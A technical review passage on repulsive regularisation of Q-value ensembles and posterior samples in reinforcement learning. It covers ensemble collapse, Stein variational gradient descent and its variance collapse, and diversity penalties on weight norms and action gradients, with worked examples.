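# Repulsive regularisation of value-function ensembles and posterior samples

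## Value estimates, ensembles and why their members come to agree

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns which actions bring reward, either from its own trials or from records of someone else's. Many methods use a value function, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. An ensemble is a set of value functions trained on the same task, and researchers treat disagreement among its members as a sign that the agent lacks data. This sign is unreliable when the members are neural networks, because they often agree even where data is lacking. Repulsive regularisation methods address this by adding a term to the training objective or update that pushes the members apart. They also apply to posterior samples, which are value functions drawn from a probability distribution over all those that fit the data. Much of their theory comes from Stein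 variational gradient descent, which moves a set of samples towards a target distribution while keeping them apart.

### Q-values and bootstrapping

The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted future reward that an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. Q-values obey the Bellman equation, in which the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next action in the next state.

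Training turns this equation into a regression problem. For example, if a recorded step has a reward of 2, γ is 0.9, and the network currently values the next action at 10, the Bellman target for the recorded action is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the network's current estimate for the recorded action is 8, the update moves it up towards 11.

The 10 is the network's own estimate, not an observed value. Training an estimate on other estimates is called bootstrapping. If the next action is really worth 4, the correct target was 5.6, so an error of 6 in one state causes an error of 5.4 in the target for the state before it, and the error will spread to earlier states.

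These errors also bias the estimates upward, because the policy favours the action with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal chance. The larger estimate is 11 three times in four and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (Werge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this overestimation as the main reason modern agents use several value networks.

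### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that collects its own data can correct its overestimates by acting on them. It tries the overvalued action, receives less than it expected, and the next updates lower the estimate.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour, such as driving logs or medical records, and cannot correct its value estimates by trying actions itself. The Bellman target still needs a value for the action that the new policy would take next, and the dataset may contain no example of that action in that state. The network can only extrapolate a value for such an action, which the papers call out-of-distribution. The policy is trained to choose actions with high estimates, so it finds those whose values the network has overestimated.

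One response is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, or to lower the value estimate of every unseen action. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, object that this rejects good unseen actions along with bad ones. They prefer to penalise an action only to the extent that its value is uncertain, which requires a measure of that uncertainty.

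### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

The relevant kind of uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from limited data and would shrink with more. Randomness in the outcomes themselves is a different kind, which remains however much the agent learns.

More data reduces uncertainty about a quantity only if the data is informative about that quantity. Young (2026) gives a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs are at point 0, where the labels are coin flips, while the label at point 1 equals a hidden bit. A million more observations at point 0 would leave the hidden bit as uncertain as before, but a single observation at point 1 would reveal it. Similarly, longer logs from a policy that never takes an action may provide no information about that action's value.

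Every member of an ensemble is trained to fit the recorded steps, so their predictions become similar there. Elsewhere, training does not directly make them agree, and differences from their random initial weights can survive. The spread, which is the standard deviation of the members' Q-values for one state and action, should therefore be small where data exist and large where they do not. This is the reason for using an ensemble. An and colleagues tested it with ten networks on halfcheetah-medium, a dataset from a simulated running robot. The spread was higher for actions chosen uniformly at random than for actions from the policy that had collected the data.

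Here is an invented case with five members and two actions. The spread is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

| Action | Five Q-values | Mean | Spread | Mean minus one spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unseen | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| B, well covered | 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 | 9 | 0.14 | 8.86 | 8.8 |

An agent that chooses by the mean picks A. A cautious agent can use a lower confidence bound, which is the mean minus some multiple of the spread, and with a multiple of one it picks B. It also picks B if it compares the lowest estimate for each action. Many algorithms use the minimum during training through a minimum target (also called clipped Q-learning), in which the lowest Q-value in the ensemble replaces the single estimate in the Bellman target.

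Exploration uses the same spread with the opposite sign. An agent that can collect data has a reason to try A, because A might be very good and trying it will show whether it is. The agent can add the spread to the mean, which gives A a score of 12 against 9.14 for B. Or it can draw one posterior sample, or one member as a stand-in, and act as if that value function were correct. Three of the five members above give A a value of 10 or more, so an agent following any of them would certainly choose A. It would not choose A if it followed the member that gives A a value of 7.

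### How the minimum depends on the number of members

The minimum looks like a different rule from the lower confidence bound, but An and colleagues show that the two are close relatives. If the N estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then approximately

E[minimum] ≈ m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) × σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Working the formula through gives an expected minimum 0.60 spreads below the mean for N = 2, 1.19 for N = 5, 1.56 for N = 10 and about 3.0 for N = 500. For action A, with its mean of 10 and spread of 2, ten members would put the expected minimum near 6.9 and five hundred would put it near 3.9.

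Adding networks therefore makes the value estimates more cautious, but it takes a lot of computation, since going from 10 to 500 networks does not quite double the penalty. An and colleagues used 500 on one dataset, hopper-medium, because their plain ensemble needed that many to learn stably. Extra members don't help if the spread is close to zero. The formula multiplies the spread by the factor in front, so the penalty is then also close to zero for any practical N.

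### Collapse

Suppose the five estimates for A had been 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2. A's value is still a guess because A is unseen, but the lower confidence bound is now 9.86 and the minimum is 9.8. The cautious agent picks A, as a single network would have done. The ensemble has collapsed, meaning that its members have converged to nearly the same function and their spread no longer reflects missing data.

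Shared data is the most obvious cause. *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2020) fitted a sine wave with two networks that differed in width, random seed, batch size and learning rate. By a standard index of similarity between networks, their outputs were 0% similar before training and 98% similar afterwards. Two networks that fit the same well-sampled curve ought to agree on it, but the paper also found this convergence in Q-networks that trained on separate batches of the agent's experience, which is more worrying. In a run of about 3,000 episodes on a simple catching game, the similarity between two Q-networks rose, fell and rose again.

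Training each ensemble member on a separate part of the dataset does not reliably make the members differ. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble trained this way whose members still differed very little. As a result, the ensemble underestimated its uncertainty and the agent became more prone to take unseen actions.

Shared targets remove disagreement less visibly. In the recorded step with a reward of 2, where A is the next action, the five targets are 8.3, 10.1, 11, 11.9 and 13.7 if each member bootstraps from its own estimate. The members' disagreement about A then carries back to the earlier state. With a shared minimum target, all five members train towards 8.3, which keeps the caution as a lower value but removes the disagreement from the target.

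Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, worked out how this affects the lower confidence bound when the networks are infinitely wide and the shared target is the mean minus one spread. Let d be the part of a member's estimates that comes from its random initial weights and remains after one round of fitting, and let B be the matrix that carries values back along the recorded steps.

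- With independent targets, the final penalty is √E[(Bd)²]. The errors travel back first and the spread comes afterwards, so the penalty can never be negative.
- With shared targets, it is B√E[d²]. The spread comes first and then travels back through B, and since B can have negative entries, the penalty can be negative too.

Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so a rule meant to be pessimistic becomes optimistic. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models on small random datasets and excluded those in which the calculation might diverge. In 221 of the remaining simulations, at least one penalty was negative. This shows that the fault can occur but doesn't establish how often it does in practice. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) gives the opposite reason for dropping shared targets on a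 set of maze tasks, which is that they make the agent too pessimistic.

Network size also affects how much ensemble members disagree. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks to classify digits, at several network widths. As the networks grew wider, their accuracy held steady and their disagreement fell, even on pictures of clothing, which they had never seen. Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself, so an ensemble of wide networks is an average of averages.

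Kirsch also appeals to a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he takes all members to end up as the same function whatever their starting weights. That looks too strong. Ghasemipour and colleagues analyse the same limit, and in their formulas the term from the initial weights remains. Whether width removes the spread seems to depend on how training starts. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study simplified networks that train only the last layer and start it at zero. If the random features are Gaussian, the variance between members is

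(posterior variance) × (squared norm of the fitted function) / (D − n − 1),

where D is the number of features, n the number of data points, and the posterior variance is what a standard Bayesian method, the Gaussian process, would report. With 100 data points, going from 200 features to 2,000 cuts this variance by a factor of about 19, though the data have not changed at all. With other kinds of features even the shape can be wrong, so that the variance is no longer proportional to the Bayesian one.

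When training starts from random weights instead, the scale of those weights, α, sets the spread. For models that fit their training data exactly, Young shows that the variance at a new point is α² times a quantity that depends on how far the point lies outside what the data determine. Doubling α therefore doubles the spread, again with no change in the data.

A falling spread alone does not prove collapse. Werge and colleagues report decreasing disagreement in agents that keep collecting data, where some decrease should happen. Agreement is a bad sign when it persists where errors are large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this for networks that make predictions on graphs. The members began from independent weights but still agreed closely on shifted data, where their errors grew.

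### Three meanings of a useful estimate

"Better uncertainty estimates" can mean at least three things, and a method may deliver one without the others.

The weakest is that the spread is higher where data are missing. This concerns only the ordering. Kirsch's wide classifiers met it rather well: as their disagreement shrank, it became slightly better at separating clothing from digits. (Earlier work that he cites found a marked deterioration for similar networks trained on colour photographs, so this is no general rule.)

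A stricter requirement is that the spread match the actual error in size. The dependence on width and initial weights counts against this, and *UNIQ* (2026), an offline method, rescales its ensemble's spread because the raw scale varies from task to task. A deeper problem is that disagreement cannot reveal an error that all members share. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that early disagreement between two value networks predicted how much Q-values would vary across training runs with different seeds, with an R² of 0.77 over 18 tasks. Early disagreement is therefore informative about the training process, but runs can agree closely and still all be wrong by the same amount.

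The last meaning is that the estimate leads to better decisions, which is what most benchmarks measure. The size of the estimate does not have to be right, because the user can tune the multiple in the lower confidence bound. Ghasemipour and colleagues mostly subtracted 4 or 8 spreads on their maze tasks, which would be extremely cautious if the spread were an accurate standard deviation. A better score does not prove that the spread was larger where data were missing, since general pessimism also reduces overestimation. High disagreement does not prove that an action is bad either. *BCPPO* (2026), which presents a method for safety-constrained agents, notes that disagreement can come from limited coverage or unstable training.

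A repulsive term can therefore succeed by one measure and have no effect on another. If it doubled every spread, their ordering would stay the same, they might match the actual error better or worse, and the lower confidence bound would change as if the user had doubled the multiple. To improve the ordering, the term has to widen the spread for A by a larger factor than the spread for B.

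## Theory: repulsion as approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference offers a principled way to set the strength of a repulsive term. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over network weights before training. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior distribution by reweighting each setting of the weights according to how well it explains the data. If ensemble members were independent posterior samples, their spread would be the epistemic uncertainty that the prior and the data imply. The repulsion strength should therefore be set so that the members resemble such samples, since a weaker or stronger term would misstate that uncertainty.

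Nobody can draw these samples directly for a network of useful size, because the posterior p contains an integral over all possible weights. The methods below need only the gradient ∇log p, which points in the direction in which p increases fastest. The integral is a constant factor in p, so it does not affect this gradient.

### Deriving the SVGD update

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, begin with samples from an arbitrary distribution q and look for the small movement that brings q towards p fastest. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

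KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)],

where x is the full list of a network's weights and E_q is an average over q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose each sample moves from x to x + εφ(x), where ε is a small step size and φ gives a direction at every point. The KL divergence becomes

E_q[log q(x) − log p(x + εφ(x)) − log det(I + ε∇φ(x))].

The determinant appears because a movement that spreads samples over a larger volume lowers their density. Differentiating at ε = 0 shows how fast the KL divergence falls:

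E_q[φ(x)·∇log p(x) + ∇·φ(x)].

The term with ∇log p is large when samples move towards more probable weights, and ∇·φ is large when neighbouring samples move apart. The objective therefore already includes repulsion, because the KL divergence contains log q, which is high when samples crowd together.

Doubling φ doubles this rate, so Liu and Wang have to limit its size. They restrict φ to functions built from a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/h), where h is the kernel width. For functions of this kind, the rate equals an inner product between φ and one particular function φ*, so the steepest descent is along φ* itself. Replacing the average over q with an average over n samples gives the SVGD update:

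xᵢ ← xᵢ + (ε/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇log p(xⱼ) + (2/h)(xᵢ − xⱼ) k(xⱼ, xᵢ)].

The term with ∇log p pulls sample i towards regions of high probability. It is an average of all the samples' gradients, with more weight on those of nearby samples. The other term, the gradient of the kernel, pushes sample i away from its neighbours. This push is strongest at a distance of √(h/2) and fades beyond that. It is zero between two samples at the same point, so identical copies would never separate, and the samples need different starting weights.

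With one sample, the kernel equals 1 and the repulsion is zero. The update is then plain gradient ascent on log p, which leads to the most probable weights, at least locally. This is ordinary network training with a penalty from the prior. Liu and Wang count this as an advantage, since a handful of samples can still predict well. The drawback is that all of SVGD's uncertainty has to come from the interaction between samples.

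A very narrow kernel has a similar effect, because samples that do not overlap climb the posterior density independently. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) shows that an ordinary ensemble is an exact special case of Stein variational gradient descent, in which the kernel equals n for identical weights and zero otherwise.

With infinitely many samples and a suitable kernel, the movement φ* is zero only if q equals p. *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Gradient Flow* (2017) proves that the samples converge to the target in this limit, but they may do so slowly. According to *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026), the convergence guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the target becomes smoother as dimensions are added. This claim relies on a conjecture that the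 paper's rate is the best possible.

These results also assume a fixed p. A Q-network's Bellman targets change as it learns, so p changes too and the theorems do not directly apply.

### Adding the missing force to an ordinary ensemble

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, start from the ordinary ensemble, in which each member climbs log p alone, and derive the term that it lacks. They treat the members as a cloud with density ρ and reduce KL(ρ‖p) by a Wasserstein gradient flow. This is steepest descent when the distance between two clouds depends on how far probability has to travel to turn one into the other. A member with weights w then moves at velocity

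dw/dt = ∇log p(w) − ∇log ρ(w).

The subtracted gradient points towards crowded regions, so subtracting it pushes members away from them. Members stop moving when the two gradients are equal everywhere, which means ρ equals p.

A finite ensemble has no usable ∇log ρ, because its density is a set of isolated points. D'Angelo and Fortuin replace ρ with a kernel density estimate, which places a smooth bump at each member and averages the bumps. The gradient of its logarithm gives the update

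wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [∇log p(wᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇ᵢk(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)],

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. The sum in the denominator normalises the force by the estimated crowding at wᵢ, and it includes the member's own bump.

The main difference from SVGD is that each member follows its own gradient of log p rather than a kernel-weighted average of all members' gradients. D'Angelo and Fortuin consider this averaging risky because kernels work poorly in high dimensions and because nearness in weight space can mislead when the posterior has several peaks. D'Angelo and colleagues see a benefit in the averaging because it gives each sample information from the others about where probability is high.

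Convergence to the posterior requires infinitely many members and a consistent estimator of ∇log ρ, whose error vanishes as the ensemble grows. A kernel density estimate becomes exact only if the kernel width also shrinks, although D'Angelo and Fortuin treat it as exact in the limit of infinitely many members. If the members form a normal distribution with variance v, a kernel of fixed width h gives an estimate with variance v + h/2. On a standard normal target, the members stop moving when v + h/2 = 1, so v = 1 − h/2. With h = 1, even an infinite ensemble would have half the correct variance. SVGD avoids this bias because, in the infinite limit, the posterior is its stationary point at any kernel width.

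The "Bayesian" in the paper's title thus refers to the limit of infinitely many ensemble members. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave explicit convergence bounds to future work, and an ensemble of five or ten networks is far from that limit. They also derive versions with two more elaborate gradient estimators, whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of members. They report that SVGD and both of these estimators fit a two-dimensional normal target almost perfectly, but they do not say this of the plain density estimate.

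### Two members on a target with a known variance

The two-member case can be solved by hand. Let the target be a standard normal distribution, so that ∇log p(x) = −x and the correct variance is 1. If the members are at x and −x, they are 2x apart, so the kernel between them is κ = exp(−4x²/h).

Under SVGD, the force on the member at x is half of

−x + κx + (4/h)κx.

The −x is this member's own pull towards the centre. The κx is the other member's pull, which has the opposite sign because that member is on the other side. The last term is the push. The forces balance when κ(1 + 4/h) = 1, which gives

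x² = (h/4) ln(1 + 4/h).

For example, when h = 1, κ is 0.2. The combined pull is then 0.8x inwards and the push is 4 × 0.2x = 0.8x outwards.

In the density-estimate version the pull is not averaged and the push has a denominator, so the force is

−x + (4/h)κx / (1 + κ).

It vanishes when κ(4/h − 1) = 1, which gives x² = (h/4) ln(4/h − 1). This has a positive solution only when h < 2. For a wider kernel, the pull exceeds the push at every distance, and both members end at zero.

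| Kernel width h | Variance under SVGD | Variance under the density-estimate update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0 |

The target is the same in every row, so with this few members the kernel width sets the spread. The variance is measured from the pair's own mean, so two independent draws from the target would average 0.5. By that standard, SVGD does reasonably well with a wide kernel. The density-estimate version does not exceed 0.28 at any width.

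SVGD's averaging accounts for the difference. When the kernel is wide, each member receives nearly as much of the other's pull as of its own, and the two almost cancel. A weak push can balance the small pull that remains. Without averaging, each member is subject to its full pull towards the centre, and a wide kernel pushes too weakly to balance it.

A fixed width also distorts comparisons between well-covered and unseen actions. If the target has variance s² instead of 1, the SVGD variance settles at (h/4) ln(1 + 4s²/h). With h = 1, this gives 0.0098 for a true variance of 0.01, but only 1.5 for a true variance of 100. The ordering is right, but the estimate falls short most where the uncertainty is greatest. The density-estimate version collapses completely wherever the true variance is h/2 or less.

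Liu and Wang set the kernel width h to the squared median distance between samples divided by ln n, and recompute it as the samples move. For two members this fixes κ at 1/2, so SVGD settles at a variance of 0.69s² and the density-estimate version at 0.23s². Both are too low, but large and small variances now shrink by the same factor. D'Angelo and Fortuin found that an adaptive width worked better in their experiments than a single tuned constant. However, the same width still applies to the whole weight vector, so it cannot suit both a weight that the data determine closely and one that they barely constrain.

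### Repelling functions instead of weights

The update so far acts on weights, but the spread that matters to an agent is in the Q-values. Members with different weights can have the same Q-values, because different weights can encode the same function. Take a network with one hidden unit that computes a·max(0, b·s) from an input s. The weights (a, b) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 2·max(0, s). A weight-space kernel pushes these two members apart even though their outputs agree for every input.

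Different weight settings can compute the same function, and larger networks have far more of these duplicates. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Ensemble members can therefore stay far apart in weight space while their Q-values converge.

*Function Space Particle Optimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) reports that methods of this kind can fail on over-parameterised models, and applies the update to the functions instead. The kernel then compares outputs, so the two networks above would count as identical.

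A function has an output for every possible input, which is too many to compare. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore evaluate each member on a batch of inputs and compute the kernel from the resulting lists of outputs. This gives a force on each output, but training can change only the weights. They convert one into the other with the Jacobian Jᵢ, the matrix of derivatives of member i's outputs with respect to its weights:

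wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε Jᵢᵀ [∇log p(fᵢ) − Σⱼ ∇ᵢk(fᵢ, fⱼ) / Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ)].

Here fᵢ is member i's list of outputs on the batch, and the gradients are taken with respect to those outputs. For the network with weights (1, 2) and input s = 1, the Jacobian is (2, 1). An outward force of 1 on the output moves the weights by ε(2, 1), which raises the output by about 5ε.

In the theory, the output would have moved by ε. The factor of 5 comes from the network's current weights, not the posterior. In a network with several inputs, a force on one output also changes the others, so the actual path can differ from the gradient flow in function space. D'Angelo and Fortuin leave the effect of the Jacobian to future work, so their convergence argument does not fully cover the update they run.

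Function-space SVGD averages the members' gradients according to how similar their outputs are, then converts the result into an update to member i's weights using only that member's Jacobian. D'Angelo and Fortuin object that distances on a batch may not reflect how far apart the functions are. D'Angelo and colleagues point to a related problem with averaging in weight space, where members with similar outputs may have very different weights and so no reason to share a gradient. Their hybrid method uses a weight-space kernel to average the gradients and a function-space kernel to push members apart.

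For value functions, the choice of batch matters more than any of the above. D'Angelo and Fortuin take the batch from the training data. Repulsion then acts on inputs where the data already pull the members together, and two members that agree on the batch count as identical under the kernel, however much they differ elsewhere. The spread for an unseen action can still grow, but only through how the network generalises from the inputs in the batch. Spread did grow away from the data in D'Angelo and Fortuin's one-dimensional regression test, where function-space repulsion recovered the uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data and weight-space repulsion did not.

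The prior also matters more for unseen actions, because no data limit the spread there. With no pull at all, the two members of the worked example would drift apart forever, though more and more slowly. In function space, the gradient of a prior over weights has no convenient formula, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it from samples. They note that one can also choose a prior that has a formula, such as a Gaussian process. Without a prior, the repulsive term still produces spread, but one can infer little about the posterior from the size of that spread.

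### Why SVGD's spread shrinks in high dimensions

SVGD tends to underestimate variance more as the number of dimensions grows, which is a serious weakness here because the dimensions are network weights. *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) traced the problem to the push between samples. For normally distributed samples, it gives an upper bound on the push that falls with the square root of the dimension when the samples' distance from the centre and their smallest variance are held constant. The pull then dominates, and *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) describes the result as, in effect, gradient ascent on log p.

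In one of the 2017 paper's own experiments, with 50 samples, the variance fell as the dimension grew even though the repulsion stayed roughly constant, so weakening repulsion does not fully explain the fall.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms*, studied the pull instead. They compared SVGD with a method that has the same push but averages its pull over the true target. The method is impractical because it requires the distribution one is trying to sample, but it is a useful comparison because its variance stays correct in high dimensions.

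When the samples follow the target exactly, SVGD's form of the pull and the equivalent form based on kernel gradients are equal on average, but they differ in how noisy they are when computed from a finite set of samples. For a normal target and a kernel width that grows with the dimension d, the mean squared error of a one-sample estimate grows in proportion to d for SVGD's form and shrinks in proportion to 1/d for the kernel-gradient form.

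Noise alone would average out over many steps if each step used fresh samples. SVGD cannot draw any, because its update is deterministic and the current samples are all it has, so the same errors persist from step to step. Ba and colleagues tested this account by removing each factor in turn:

- Estimating the pull from many more samples, with the number growing in proportion to d, restored the correct variance.
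- Drawing fresh starting points at every step, and moving them through all the earlier updates, also restored it with only ten samples per update. The cost grows with the square of the number of steps.

Either change alone prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the collapse occurs only with both the noise and the reuse of samples. Both changes take too many resources to be practical.

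Ba and colleagues also derived the size of the effect. For a standard normal target, as n and d grow together with n/d below 1, SVGD's variance in each dimension tends to

(n/d) / (e − 1) ≈ 0.58 n/d.

The derivation assumes that the settled samples have similar lengths and are only weakly correlated. *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) gives the published version of this analysis and reports that such predictions are accurate.

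The two-member calculation leads to the same formula. If n members are at equal distances from each other around the centre, as random points roughly are in high dimensions, the SVGD forces balance when 1 − κ = 2nκ/h. Ba and colleagues scale the kernel so that κ is about 1/e, which makes h equal to the squared distance between members, or about 2d times the variance. Solving for the variance gives n/(d(e − 1)).

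With the median rule, κ is 1/n instead and the variance is (ln n)/d. Ten members in 1,000 dimensions would have a variance of 0.0023 where the correct value is 1, so their standard deviation would be about a twentieth of what it should be. A hundred members would only double the variance. On this arrangement, the density-estimate update gives about half the variance of SVGD, so following each member's own gradient does not prevent the collapse.

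A network's posterior has many peaks, unlike a standard normal distribution, so these figures are not predictions for a Q-ensemble. Members that start near different peaks can stay there regardless of the repulsion. The resulting spread comes from the starting weights, and the Bayesian argument does not explain why its size should be right. In function space, the relevant dimension is the number of inputs in the batch, which is usually far smaller than the number of weights but may still exceed the number of members.

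### Remedies for variance collapse

Several methods reduce the number of dimensions in which the samples interact. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) projects the samples onto single directions, where the repulsion does not weaken. It recovered the variance of a standard normal target with 50, 100 and 200 samples, while SVGD's samples tended towards a single point when there were few of them and the dimension was high. Grassmann SVGD projects the samples onto subspaces instead. Message-passing SVGD splits the target into small groups of related variables, which requires knowing in advance which variables are related. *Augmented Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2023) removes this requirement.

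*ELBOing Stein* (2024) replaces each sample with a small distribution with its own adjustable width, so the spread need not come entirely from differences between samples. On a normal target where SVGD collapsed, twenty of these distributions kept the correct variance, and a single normal distribution recovered the target exactly. The test favours this method because a normal distribution naturally fits a normal target.

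*Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) uses a different rule for moving samples, but this rule severely overestimates the variance in high dimensions. Alternating it with about 20 SVGD steps, which underestimate the variance, gave a fairly accurate result.

Adding random noise to each update addresses the reuse of samples more directly. D'Angelo and colleagues describe a version in which the noise makes a finite set of samples converge to the target over time, whereas the deterministic update needs infinitely many samples. They caution that the noisy samples at any moment may not be the best finite summary of the posterior.

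The remedy that needs the least extra computation is to multiply the repulsion by a constant c. *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* (MacDonald, Sisson and Pathiraja, 2025) proves that, with infinitely many samples, the samples then settle into a distribution proportional to p raised to the power 1/c instead of p. For a normal target, this makes the variance c times too large. With few samples, the excess variance can offset the collapse. Setting c to the square root of the dimension raised the average variance of the weights on eight of ten regression datasets, without noticeably more computation. Eight datasets had reference samples from a slower and more reliable method, and on seven of these the change also brought the samples closer to the reference.

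The two-member example shows why c is hard to choose in advance. With repulsion of strength c, SVGD settles at x² = (h/4) ln(1 + 4c/h). For h = 1, c = 13.4 gives the correct variance of 1, but with infinitely many members the same c would give a variance of 13.4. MacDonald and colleagues likewise expect the best scaling to depend on the number of samples, the target and the kernel, and recommend tuning it.

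## Theory: the penalties used on value functions

Most repulsive terms for Q-ensembles use a simple measure of disagreement instead of a kernel. Training minimises the Bellman error, which is the squared difference between a network's estimate and its target, minus this measure multiplied by a coefficient. It therefore raises the disagreement while fitting the data. Published versions spread the sizes of the networks' weights, the slopes of their Q-values or the Q-values themselves. They also differ in where they compute the disagreement, which largely determines whether the spread grows faster for unseen actions than for well-covered ones.

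### Unequal weight norms

Sheikh and Bölöni apply their penalty to the weights. Let ℓᵢ be the norm of network i, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The loss for that network is

E[(Qᵢ(s, a) − Y)²] − λ I(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N),

where I measures how unequal the N norms are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the networks share a rule for the target Y, which uses either the lowest Q-value in the ensemble or the average. Sheikh and Bölöni picked the best λ for each task from values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵.

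They compare five choices of I. Four are measures of income inequality from economics. The fifth, MeanVector, reverses consensus optimisation, in which a penalty draws separately trained models towards a common value. Here are the five measures for three networks with norms 8, 10 and 12, which have a mean of 10 and a geometric mean of 9.865.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | average absolute difference over all N² ordered pairs, divided by twice the mean | 0.089 |
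| Theil index | average of (ℓᵢ/mean) × ln(ℓᵢ/mean) | 0.013 |
| Atkinson index, with its parameter at 1 | 1 − (geometric mean)/mean | 0.014 |
| Variance of logarithms | average of (ln ℓᵢ − ln geometric mean)² | 0.027 |
| MeanVector | (mean − ℓᵢ)², separately for each network | 4, 0 and 4 |

The norms of the three pairs of networks differ by 2, 4 and 2. The Gini coefficient uses the average difference over nine pairs, because each pair counts twice and each network is also paired with itself, with a difference of zero. That average is 16/9, and dividing it by 20, twice the mean norm, gives a coefficient of 0.089. The pseudocode in the paper uses squared norms, which would give 0.17.

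The Atkinson index's parameter sets how much the smallest norms count. When the parameter is 1, the formula printed in the paper has an extra division by N, so equal norms would not give an index of zero. The table uses the standard form.

Sheikh, Phielipp and Boloni (2022), in *Maximizing Ensemble Diversity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added penalties of this kind to five ensemble algorithms, for both continuous and discrete actions. They call the set MED-RL. According to the project page, *MED-RL* (2022), the penalties maximise diversity "in parameter space".

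The main weakness of the approach is that none of the five measures depends on the state or action. The small network from the previous section, which computes a·max(0, b·s), shows the problem. The weights (a, b) = (1, 2) and (0.5, 4) both give 2·max(0, s), but their norms are 2.24 and 4.03, so their Gini coefficient is 0.14. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, 2) give opposite functions, but their norms are equal, so all five measures are zero. The penalty can therefore favour two identical value functions over two opposite ones.

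A norm changes only when the weight vector gets longer or shorter, so the gradient of each measure points along the weight vector itself. All five measures shorten the weight vector of the network with the smallest norm, which amounts to extra weight decay (the standard penalty that shrinks weights towards zero), and lengthen that of the network with the largest norm.

This can still widen the spread indirectly. In a network with three layers of weights, max(0, x) units and no bias terms, making every weight 1% larger increases the magnitude of every output by about 3%. Minimising the Bellman error counteracts this change on the recorded steps but not elsewhere, so part of the difference may remain for unseen actions. However, the size of that difference depends on the size of the Q-values, and there is no reason for it to match the amount of missing data.

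Training can also avoid the effect by moving weight between layers, as in the change from (1, 2) to (0.5, 4). With MeanVector or the variance of logarithms, such moves can lower the loss without limit, and only a small λ and a finite training run limit the norms. The other three measures have upper bounds.

In practice, the penalty does change the outputs. Sheikh and Bölöni trained two networks on the game PixelCopter with one random seed. Without the penalty, the norms stayed nearly equal, although each network trained on its own batches. With a Gini penalty and λ = 10⁻⁸, they became very unequal. Across the experiments with two networks, the similarity of the outputs was above 96% in almost all cases without a penalty and about 90% with one. The similarity index ignores overall scale, so the networks' outputs must have differed by more than a constant factor. But the index is computed over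 a whole set of inputs, so it doesn't show whether the outputs differed on unseen actions or on familiar ones.

### Slopes that point in different directions

An and colleagues work with the action gradient of a Q-network, which measures how fast its Q-value changes with each component of the action. The method therefore needs continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints.

Suppose that all N members agree at a recorded action a, as training encourages them to. Let w be a direction of length 1 and k a small distance, so that a + kw is a nearby action that the data may not cover. If gⱼ is member j's action gradient at a, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

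Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k w·gⱼ.

The members agree on Q(s, a), so any spread at the new action has to come from their gradients:

Var(Qⱼ(s, a + kw)) ≈ k² wᵀVw,

where V is the variance matrix of the gradients. If the gradients nearly coincide, V is small and the members agree about the unseen action as well. The minimum over the ensemble then hardly penalises it.

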